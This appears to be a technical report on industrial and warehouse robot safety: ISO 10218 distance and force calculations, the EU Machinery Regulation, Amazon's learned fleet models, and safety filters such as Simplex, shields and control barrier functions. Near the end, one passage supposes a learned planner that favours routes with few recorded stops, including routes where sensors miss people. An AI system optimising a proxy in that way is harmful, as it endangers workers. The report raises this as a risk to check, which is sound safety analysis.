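| Robot speed (m/s) | Stopping time (s) | Stopping distance (m) | Minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.24 |
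| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 1.72 |
| 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.27 |

The same equation gives the highest speed allowed at any distance. With a person two metres away, this robot may approach her at up to 1.76 m/s. At 0.9 metres the limit is 0.58 m/s, and at about half a metre the robot must already have stopped. Within the limit, software may choose the speed and path that maximize output. It may not give up the last ten centimetres of the required distance to go faster, however valuable the order, because the distance is a hard constraint rather than a penalty.

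Slower software also requires more floor space. In the example, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the required distance, because the person and the robot move that much closer together in that time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* works through a similar case in which the robot needs 1.9 metres of separation but the workstation has only 1.5. The designers could slow the robot, improve its brakes, move the sensors, restrict the shared area or put up a barrier, and they can compare these options before anyone buys the equipment.

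Keeping a safe distance can reduce output slightly or greatly. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot whose stop zone grows and shrinks with its speed. Stopping for people added 11 per cent to its production time.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, found a much larger loss of output in a simulation of just over four hours. A robot that followed a fixed path and used the standard speed limit completed only 41 laps of its task. Another controller, which also had to keep the robot at a distance but could leave the path to avoid the person, completed 994 laps, although it strayed far from the path. The recorded person may have come near the robot unusually often. Still, a result like 41 laps gives a plant manager a strong reason to look for a way to shorten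 the required distance.

### What the formula assumes about people

The easiest way to shorten the calculated distance is to assume that people move more slowly. According to Bricher and Müller's *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (2025), the 2016 specification assumes a speed of 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s when people are within half a metre, if no sensor measures their speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum of 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. With the paper's other figures, this makes the required distance 18 centimetres shorter than it would be at 1.6 m/s.

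The paper describes a laboratory experiment, and a lower speed may be reasonable where nobody has room to take a full step. But it also reports how long the robot spent closer than the minimum distance. This helps researchers tune a controller, although in a factory the time should be zero.

A speed of 1.6 m/s is only a brisk walk. According to ISO's summary, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling (ISO, 2010). A person 1.24 metres from the robot in the example and running towards it at 4 m/s would reach it in about a quarter of a second, while it was still moving at roughly half its original speed. The system would have detected her and braked as designed, but its model of how people move would have been wrong.

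Some new machines also break the assumption that the hazard stays where the designer put it. A humanoid robot can walk towards the light curtain meant to keep people away from it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that the robot's stopping time also depends on its balance and on where it is in its stride. The paper therefore uses the longest stopping time measured in tests and restricts where the robot may walk and how fast. It does not treat the resulting safety distance as certified.

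A plant can also adjust its protective zones using data on where people go. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) proposes tracking people in a cell, building a heat map of their positions and suggesting new zones. It then compares the new zones with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. The map could show that staff often stand where the designer did not expect. But a cleaner who comes once a month would barely show up on it, so an engineer who removed protection from the empty parts of the map could leave occasional visitors unprotected.

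### Limiting the force of a collision

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. The 2025 edition gives pressure and force limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes between a brief blow that lets the body part recoil and clamping that traps a hand or arm between the robot and something else. Clamping is more dangerous because the person cannot move away while the robot keeps pushing.

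*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives a simple estimate of the highest safe speed for a passing blow. It is the force limit divided by √(kμ), where k is the stiffness of the contact and μ combines the masses of the robot and the body part. With a force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 22,500 newtons per metre, a body part of 6 kilograms and a robot of 12 kilograms, μ is 4 kilograms and the highest speed is 0.5 m/s. Padding that cuts the stiffness to a quarter doubles the speed to 1.0 m/s. These masses and limits are illustrative, and an integrator still has to measure the forces on the real installation.

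Limiting force also protects people whom the system fails to detect, as long as the designer has anticipated which part of the body the robot could hit and what it will be carrying. A force of 150 newtons is harmless when spread over a broad padded surface but can pierce skin when applied through a sharp edge, and a hot metal bolt burns skin even at low force.

A robot that relies on force limits is slow even when nobody is near. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring or fences to remain the better choice for faster work. Bricher and Müller combined separation monitoring with force limits, so that the robot worked quickly while people were far away and slowed to a speed that met the limits as they approached. This shortened each cycle by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment. Their experiment was a small feasibility study, and the robot again depended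 on detecting people, this time early enough to slow down.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

A distance limit doesn't protect anyone if the scanner that enforces it has failed, so engineers grade safety functions by performance level, from a to e. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls, ties each level to an average rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to act when somebody needs it.

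| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running. But if 1,000 cells each run for 4,000 hours a year, one safety function at level d would have between 0.4 and 4 dangerous failures a year across all the cells. Regular checks matter because a failure injures somebody only if a person depends on the function before anyone finds the fault.

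Engineers mostly calculate these rates from data on components, because testing would take too long. To be 95 per cent confident that a function fails less than once in a million hours, they would need about three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure.

The 2011 edition generally required level d for every safety function. Part 2 now gives each function its own default level, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The default is c for the emergency stop and d for the protective stop, which sensors and gates trigger. A designer may choose another level after a more thorough risk assessment. The usual level for Class I robots is b.

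The old rule also required an architecture called category 3, in which no single fault may disable the safety function. This usually means two independent channels. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* explains that category 3 is no longer mandatory if the calculated failure rate is low enough. This gives designers more freedom, but if they omit the second channel, they lose some protection against faults that the calculation missed.

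A function that never fails can still guard the wrong area. If a plant fitted a heavier gripper to the robot in the example, the robot's stopping time might rise from 0.3 to 0.45 seconds. At the same speed it would then need a distance of 1.56 metres, but the scanner's field would still be set for 1.24. The scanner would detect everyone who entered that field, but about 30 centimetres too late.

Some of the new rules help with this problem. Robots can now have safety functions that limit their stopping time and distance, so a robot carrying a heavier load would have to slow down. The standard also requires safeguards for safety settings, including a checksum, a number that is calculated from the settings and changes if somebody alters them. A matching checksum shows that the settings are the ones the integrator approved, but the integrator may have approved the wrong field.

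Some hazards involve no failed component, as with the Australian haul trucks. For these, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* recommends analysing scenarios rather than failure rates, especially when a system relies on learned perception. A useful scenario for a robot cell would be a repairer kneeling behind a pallet, or two people entering and only one leaving.

### Where the standard stops

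ISO 10218 applies to industrial workplaces, which Part 2 defines as places where public access is restricted or the public is "not reasonably expected to be present" for the robot's tasks (ISO, 2025). Factories, laboratories and warehouses qualify. The standard does not cover hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access, and it excludes service robots, medical robots and household products.

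A site can cross this boundary without changing anything about the robot. For example, a factory might hold an open day and let families walk past a cell whose sensors and speeds are still as the integrator left them. The risk assessment considered only working adults, but a child may run, ignore a warning light or reach through a gap too small for an adult.

The force limits also depend on whose bodies researchers measured. The bibliography of the 2016 specification lists a study of pain sensitivity from the University of Mainz and a 1988 report on the body measurements of male military aviators. The 1988 report presumably helped supply the masses in the specification's body model. ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the limits to change in later editions, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 edition kept them. The standard covers a small woman working on a packing line, but some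 of the numbers used to protect her may fit her body poorly.

ISO now counts an arm on a mobile base as an industrial robot, but Part 2 of the standard does not cover the hazards of driving the base around. The arm may therefore comply while the vehicle underneath needs a separate assessment. Forklift trucks are also outside the scope.

Part 2 also excludes hazards related to food processing or hygiene, but its basic requirements still apply to robots in food plants. An arm that stacks boxes of food can crush a person just as an arm that stacks car parts can, so the standard's rules on restarting and on keeping people from being trapped in a cell are relevant to plants like the two in Goseong.

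### Planning for foreseeable misuse

Inside this boundary, integrators have to plan for some misuse as well as correct use. Part 2 covers hazards under "specified conditions of misuse which are reasonably foreseeable by the integrator". A worker who climbs a fence because the gate is at the far end of the line is misusing the cell, but the integrator could have predicted this from the layout.

The wording allows a careless integrator to foresee very little. A fairer test would be what a competent person would expect after watching the work and reading accident reports. Somebody who knows how Kenji Urada died in 1981 would foresee that a worker might climb over a fence. The Deco-Pak case shows that staff may disable guards within weeks, so an integrator should first redesign the guard that will interrupt production most often.

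"Misuse" also poorly describes much of what goes wrong. An integrator who looks only for people breaking rules could miss the technician in the hypothetical warehouse, especially if no rule covers fallen boxes.

A risk assessment can wrongly treat rare tasks as negligible. Risk depends on both how often people are exposed to a hazard and how dangerous each exposure is. If an operator reaches into a cell 10,000 times a year, with a one in 100 million chance of serious injury each time, the annual risk is one in 10,000. A repairer who enters only five times a year, with a one in 50,000 chance each time, faces the same annual risk. An assessment that leaves out the repairer covers more than 99.9 per cent of the entries but only half the combined risk.

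### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, a manufacturer must assess its risks, meet the regulation's health and safety requirements, prepare technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Anyone who later makes a substantial modification that affects safety, including a factory that rebuilds its own robot cell, can take on the manufacturer's duties.

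Machines that share a space with people must be designed to prevent dangerous contact and to take account of psychological stress. Control systems must withstand foreseeable attempts at sabotage. A machine that learns must stay within the task and movement space its manufacturer defined. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its safety limits in a way that creates a hazard. Autonomous mobile machines must work in a protected enclosed area or be able to detect nearby people and obstacles.

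These duties are compulsory, while ISO 10218 is a voluntary way to meet some of them. On 7 September 2026 the EU published references to both parts in its Official Journal under the old directive. According to IBF Solutions, authorities now presume that a machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers if its manufacturer follows both parts. The regulation is due to replace the directive less than five months after the references were published, so manufacturers should check whether this "presumption of conformity" also applies under the new law.

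The regulation protects any person in a machine's danger zone, whether or not they work there. If a company puts an industrial arm in a shop, it still has to protect customers, even though it cannot rely on ISO 10218 for the hazards they face.

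## Putting a safety limit above a planner that optimises or learns

A required distance protects people only if some part of the robot enforces it. This is harder when the software that chooses the robot's movements searches for faster routes or has learned from data, because its designers cannot list in advance every movement it might choose. Many engineers therefore put the limit in a separate component, a safety filter, which checks each movement before the robot makes it. Amazon's warehouses are a good example to examine because the company has described both its learned traffic models and how technicians enter the robots' floor.

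### How DeepFleet learns traffic

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of them carry shelves or packages across a floor that the software divides into a grid. According to Amazon's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots*, an older path planner routed each robot without accounting for the others, so it could send several into the same bottleneck.

DeepFleet, a set of models Amazon introduced in 2025, forecasts robot traffic. Amazon says simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, but a learned model can estimate the result quickly.

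*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, compares four versions of a model. The most accurate one predicts each robot's next action from its position, heading, destination and load, together with the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor cells and the 100 nearest objects. In training, the model receives a recorded situation and assigns a probability to each possible action, such as moving forward, turning, loading a shelf or waiting. The training program then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the action the robot took. Training used about five million robot-hours of warehouse records.

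They then had the model forecast 60 seconds of traffic on seven floors left out of the training data. Its predicted positions were off by 8.7 metres on average, even after adjusting for differences in timing. Its estimate of the share of time that robots lost to congestion was off by only 3.4 per cent. Such forecasts can help a planner avoid a traffic jam, but an error of 8.7 metres is far too large for deciding whether a robot will hit a technician.

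Amazon says DeepFleet improves the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. The research paper reports only tests of the models' predictions, so it does not support this figure. Amazon's accounts also leave some doubt about how much the models already do. The company's research article says that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, but ends by describing task assignment as a longer-term goal.

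The paper lists robots, floor cells and objects such as shelves and charging stations as inputs, but not people. Technicians may still affect the forecasts indirectly, because the records include any detours and waits they caused. Training rewards accurate imitation rather than fast routes. Optimisation begins at the next step, when a planner uses the forecasts to choose the routes that save the most time. The paper's congestion measure, a proxy for the kind of figure Amazon eventually wants to optimise, counts only the time that robots lose to one another, so keeping a metre of floor free for a person would not improve it.

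### How technicians enter the robots' floor

Fetching a fallen box put the technician in the hypothetical warehouse in danger. At Amazon this job is routine, and the planner receives information about the person who does it. According to Amazon, Gregory Moss, a technician at a Californian site, uses a vest to switch on an "access path" before he walks out to retrieve an item. Robots slow down or reroute around the area where he is working, and they stop if they get too close to him. Between 25 and 30 people on his shift wear such a vest.

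Before the vest, staff marked the cells where they would be working, and the planner routed robots around those cells. Brad Porter, then a vice president at Amazon Robotics, told TechCrunch in 2019 that the vest makes this step unnecessary and lets robots detect the wearer from further away. The older method recorded a person only as a group of closed cells, so anyone who marked the wrong cells or wandered out of the right ones would be standing where the planner could still send robots.

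Porter also cited physical barriers, training and the robots' obstacle detection as protections. He called tests of the vest a huge success and said staff had activated it more than a million times. That number measures how much they used it, but not how often it failed or prevented a collision. The vest protects only people who wear it and switch it on. A colleague who runs in without one to help somebody depends on the barriers and the robots' sensors.

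### A penalty and a constraint applied to the same two routes

Suppose the planner in the hypothetical warehouse has two routes to a packing station. Route A takes 100 seconds and avoids a walkway. Route B takes 90 seconds and crosses it. The planner's model estimates that somebody is on the walkway on 1 per cent of trips, and the designers have added a penalty of 500 seconds for crossing while a person is there. Route B's expected total is then 90 + 0.01 × 500 = 95 seconds, so the planner chooses it. The planner would choose Route A only if the penalty were more than 1,000 seconds.

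The break-even penalty is the time saved divided by the estimated chance that somebody is there:

| Estimated chance of a person on the walkway | Penalty at which B stops winning |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 seconds |
| 0.1% | 10,000 seconds |
| 0.01% | 100,000 seconds |
| 0 | No finite penalty is enough |

The planner in the last row has no people in its model. It therefore multiplies the penalty by zero and scores B at 90 seconds, no matter how large the penalty is.

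A penalty that works can also stop working when the software improves. If a better search finds a way across the walkway that saves 30 seconds instead of 10, the break-even penalty at a 1 per cent chance rises from 1,000 to 3,000 seconds. If designers instead set a very large penalty, such as ten million seconds, a difference of one in a million between two estimated chances would count as much as 10 seconds of travel. No model of a warehouse is that precise, so errors in estimating tiny probabilities would determine many of the routes.

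Suppose the designers replace the penalty with a rule that a robot may enter the walkway only while sensors show that it is empty. None of the cases in the table includes such a reading, so the rule excludes route B in all of them. This holds even if a model puts the chance at zero, because the rule depends on sensor readings rather than estimates.

If the company then installs a sensor that covers the walkway, robots can use route B again and wait at the edge whenever somebody is there. With an average wait of 20 seconds on 1 per cent of trips, B takes 90.2 seconds on average. A good sensor recovers almost all the time lost to the rule, which gives the company a commercial reason to buy one.

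A fleet can use both a penalty and a hard constraint. The penalty can steer robots away from busy walkways early, which avoids unnecessary stops, and the constraint can apply when a robot reaches the edge of a walkway. Amazon's system appears to work roughly this way, since the vest changes routes from a distance and the robots also stop at close range.

*Runtime Safety Engineering* (2026) gives example constraints for a mobile robot. The robot must stay further from any person than its braking distance. It may travel at no more than 1.0 metre per second (m/s) within two metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within one metre. It must also never enter or remain in a restricted zone. If a technician closes a zone while the robot is inside, this last rule could make it drive off beside her, so designers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

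### Simplex: a simple controller that can take over

If the safety constraint exists only inside the planner, a mistake in the planner's model can make it fail. The Simplex architecture therefore has a separate software monitor that switches between a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe and a simple one that engineers trust. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says that engineers first proposed the architecture for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems.

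*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller does not need to be able to do the whole job. In a warehouse, it might only brake. But the monitor must hand over control while the trusted controller can still prevent the accident.

Suppose a robot is driving at 2 m/s towards an occupied walkway and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs one metre to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the robot covers 20 centimetres between checks. When the robot is 1.3 metres away, continuing would bring it to 1.1 metres, where it could still brake in time, so the monitor lets the complex controller continue. At the next check, continuing would bring the robot to 0.9 metres, which is too close. The monitor therefore switches to the brakes at 1.1 metres, and the robot stops ten centimetres short of the walkway.

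This calculation is easy for braking in a straight line. For other manoeuvres, engineers have to work out the recoverable states, which are all those from which the trusted controller can bring the machine back to safety. If they include too many, the monitor may switch too late, while including too few makes it interrupt the better controller when there is no danger.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these needless interruptions. Their wheeled robot follows a path, as a parcel robot would on a pavement, and must stay within one metre of it at speeds of up to 1.5 m/s. A controller trained to imitate recorded driving normally steers the robot. Two versions of a simple controller, which aims for a point further along the path, can take over.

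Whether a simple controller can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so the recoverable states were calculated before the robot drove, separately for each narrow range of sharpness. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates which ranges the next stretch of path could fall into, and accepts the learned controller's action only if the robot could recover in all of them. This gives the learned controller more freedom than if the monitor had to allow for every possible bend. After the simple controller takes over, the monitor returns control to the learned controller once the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path, so that the two do not keep swapping.

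Jäger and colleagues tested the design in two kinds of simulation and then on the real robot. They report that it protected the robot from both deliberately introduced faults and the learned controller's mistakes. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands. That is fast enough for a small onboard computer to run it alongside other software.

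In this experiment, "safe" means within a metre of the path. A pedestrian standing on the path would not change which states count as recoverable, so a delivery robot would need a sensor and another rule to protect her.

### Shields: blocking the actions that lead to trouble

A shield lets the complex controller choose actions but removes some of its options. The designer lists the forbidden states, such as a robot on an occupied walkway. The software then adds any state from which every available action might lead to a listed state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. While the robot is running, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a listed state.

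Suppose a robot on a grid moves a whole number of cells at each step and can change that number by at most one between steps. It has just moved two cells, and three free cells remain before the walkway. If it speeds up to three cells a step, it will end that step on the last free cell without breaking any rule. But it must then move at least two cells on the following step, which takes it onto the walkway. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration but lets the robot continue at two cells a step or slow down.

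This method gives a guarantee only if the model of the robot and its surroundings is right, and the model is often wrong for robots with learned controllers working among loose objects. *CarryOn* (2026) tested a shield based on geometric checks in simulation, where robot arms had to avoid obstacles and hands. With one learned controller, shielded robots broke a safety rule in 17.2 per cent of episodes, compared with 42.0 per cent under an adapted version of another safety method. With a second controller, the rate fell from 44.8 to 26.1 per cent.

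These are large improvements, but a factory could not accept a violation in one of every four or six attempts. The robots completed the task without a violation in only about one episode in seven. In most of the other episodes, the arm hit nothing it should have avoided but didn't finish the task, so the violation rate alone overstates how useful the shielded robots were.

### Control barrier functions: slowing down before the limit

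The Simplex monitor in the braking example does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function makes the correction gradual. It is a number, h, that the software calculates from the robot's state and that is zero or more as long as the state is safe. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The safety margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If a proposed action breaks this condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that meets it.

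For the robot approaching the walkway, a suitable function is the distance left over after an emergency stop, h = d − v²/2a, where d is the distance to the walkway, v the speed and a the strongest braking available. Let u be the robot's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives a limit on the acceleration:

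u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

With v at 2 m/s, a at 2 m/s² and α at 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to walkway (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | Speed up |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Keep its speed |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | Brake at half strength or harder |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | Brake at full strength |

The robot can always satisfy the rule, because full braking does so whenever h is zero or more. A larger α delays the correction. With α at 4 per second, the robot could keep its speed until it was 1.5 metres from the walkway, which saves time but leaves less room for errors.

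One such error is a wrong value for the brakes. If a heavy load limits the robot's braking to 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.33 metres to stop from 2 m/s. The filter would still allow that speed one metre from the walkway, and the robot would run 33 centimetres onto it. Such discrepancies are normal. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the filter's model gave the robot's mass as 96 kilograms, but the robot weighed 102 on a scale. That filter is designed to tolerate such differences, while a simpler one needs a wider margin.

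Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex partly because of other weaknesses in barrier-function filters. Near the limit, small fluctuations can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out motors. The calculation may also take too long, or there may be no action that satisfies all the rules at once. Constructing a valid barrier function for a complicated machine is often an unsolved problem.

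### A filter on a humanoid robot

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests a barrier-function filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose arms an operator controlled through a virtual-reality headset. The robot had to operate one of two switches on a wall with a tool on its wrist. The filter had to keep the tool at least five centimetres from the other switch.

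Before each set of trials, the researchers used the robot's head camera to model the forbidden switch and the nearby walls as boxes. The filter then checked the operator's commands about 50 times a second. Each command could close at most 35 per cent of the remaining distance to the five-centimetre margin, so a tool ten centimetres outside the margin could move at most 3.5 centimetres closer in one step. If the operator kept pushing at the boundary, the arm returned to its starting position and stayed there until the operator restarted it.

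The operator completed 12 rounds, six from each of two standing positions. In each round, the operator first tried to operate the correct switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the wrong one. The robot never operated the wrong switch. It operated the correct one in ten rounds, and in the other two the tool, mounted on one arm, could not reach it.

The commands never crossed the five-centimetre limit, but the real arm lagged behind them and at one point was 49.04 millimetres from the box. Crossing the limit by less than a millimetre is harmless here, though it shows that constraining the commands does not fully constrain the machine. The gap between commanded and actual positions would be larger for a heavy vehicle.

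The filter was fast enough, passing most commands unchanged and taking about half a millisecond to optimise the rest. But in one round the tool moved past the edge of the forbidden box, where the filter could no longer calculate its limits, and the arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator intervened. In another round, the arm froze for almost nine seconds because the filter rejected every version of the command it tried. Freezing was safe for an arm in front of a wall, but a warehouse robot that froze for a minute would block an aisle, and somebody would probably walk out to see what was wrong.

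The experiment protected unpowered switches rather than people, and the model did not change after the researchers built it. If somebody had put a hand between the tool and the wall during a round, the filter would have had no box for the hand and would have passed the command.

Liu and colleagues tried an outdated map in a separate simulation, in which the robot had to press a button on a panel. The robot still pressed the button when the panel had shifted by 30 millimetres. When the panel had turned by five degrees, the robot failed to press the button but touched nothing it shouldn't have. Two runs are too few to show that such errors are usually harmless, and an outdated map can just as easily place a forbidden object further away than it really is.

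Filters can also work with moving people if sensors keep updating the people's positions. *SHIELD* (2025) put a barrier-function filter on the same model of humanoid and let a user with a joystick steer it straight towards people to test whether the filter kept it away. This test is closer to what a warehouse needs than one with fixed switches.

### What the definitions leave out

A filter enforces the rule its designers wrote, which may not cover every danger. In 2018 more than 50 workers at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey needed treatment after a can of bear repellent burst, and 24 went to hospital. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) says that a robot punctured the can while doing exactly what its designers intended, and that its safety system took no account of what it was carrying. Shortly after the event, TechCrunch reported only that a robot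 may have been involved. If the later account is right, even a perfect rule about distance from people would not have helped, because the gas reached workers the robot never approached.

Sensors also detect objects that the software cannot identify. A cautious filter treats each of these objects as a person until there is good evidence that it is something else, which Uber's software at Tempe did not do.

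The cautious default slows work. In Vision Systems Design's *Amazon is testing an autonomous and collaborative robot*, Brennan, who advises a company that was trying out autonomous robots, says the robots move more slowly than people and stop when they detect an obstacle. Because people leave things lying around, these stops create choke points.

In an invented example, a fleet of 100 robots runs around the clock, and each false stop holds up one robot and the five behind it for 30 seconds, losing three minutes of robot time. At 400 false stops a day, the fleet loses 20 of its 2,400 robot-hours, or less than 1 per cent. At 4,000 a day it loses over 8 per cent, nearly as much as Amazon says DeepFleet gains. Managers would then be under pressure to make the sensors less sensitive.

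A planner that learns could create a similar problem even if nobody changes the sensors. If its training data record stops only as lost time, it will learn to favour routes where robots rarely stop. Most of these routes probably have few people on them, which is a good reason to use them, but others may have people whom the sensors miss, perhaps behind a blind corner. The two kinds of route look alike in the data. This risk follows from how such training works rather than from a reported accident. A warehouse could check for it by comparing the stops on each route with an independent record of where people were, such as the activations of technicians' vests.

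### Whether a learned detector may protect people

Simplex monitors, shields and barrier functions all require data on where people are. Traditional safety scanners detect that something is in a zone but don't identify it. A camera with a learned detector can distinguish a person from a pallet, but engineers disagree about whether a safety function may depend on such a detector.

The EHS Today article, by an executive of the warehouse robot maker Vecna Robotics, argues that AI can choose routes and learn from repeated trips, but that the system that stops the robot should follow "defined, verifiable logic rather than probabilistic judgment" and should work even when the navigation software has misread the scene. Nobody fully understands how a learned detector will behave in every situation, so nobody can predict how it will fail. Strictly separating the AI from the stopping system may suit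 Vecna's products, but the argument does not depend on that.

A rough calculation supports it. Suppose a robot meets people ten times an hour and its detector misses one person in 1,000, which would be very good for a camera. It would miss someone 10,000 times in a million hours. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in that time. To match that, the detector could miss only one person in ten million. The comparison is not exact, because the performance levels were designed mainly around failing components and a robot often misses a person without hitting them. But the gap is so wide that better training alone is unlikely to close it soon, and proving that it had closed would take tens of millions of test encounters.

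*The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction*, in Supply & Demand Chain Executive, describes person-detecting models as the main trend in the next generation of warehouse safety, and argues that safety equipment should support efficient work rather than limit it. The article is a trade magazine's case for new products and offers little evidence. A stronger argument for learned detectors is that a camera might detect a man on a pallet whom an ankle-height scanner misses. A detector that reduced false stops would also give staff less reason to bypass it, which could make a site safer even if the detector sometimes made mistakes.

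Much of the disagreement disappears if the learned detector can only add protection. If the robot stops whenever either the scanner or the camera detects something, the camera can catch the man on the pallet, and the scanner still works as before if the camera misses somebody. But this arrangement removes no false stops and adds some of its own. The camera could save time only if it were allowed to cancel stops, for example by classing the object in front of the scanner as an empty box. If it mistook a person for a box, that person would lose the protection the scanner would have given. A company that wants the camera to cancel stops therefore has to prove much more about it than one that uses it only to add them.

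Standards bodies have begun to address this, mostly through guidance so far. In 2024, ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It separates AI components that engineers can assess with existing safety methods from those that need additional measures and those for which no adequate method exists yet. The report sets no requirements. The EU's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour evolves, so manufacturers cannot certify these components themselves.

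According to EHS Today, Part 2 of the American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, requires companies that deploy these robots to assess the risks of each site before installation. If a robot uses a learned detector, the assessment should test the detector with the lighting, clothing and clutter found at that site, and with people in the positions its training data are least likely to contain, such as a technician lying on the floor to reach under a shelf.
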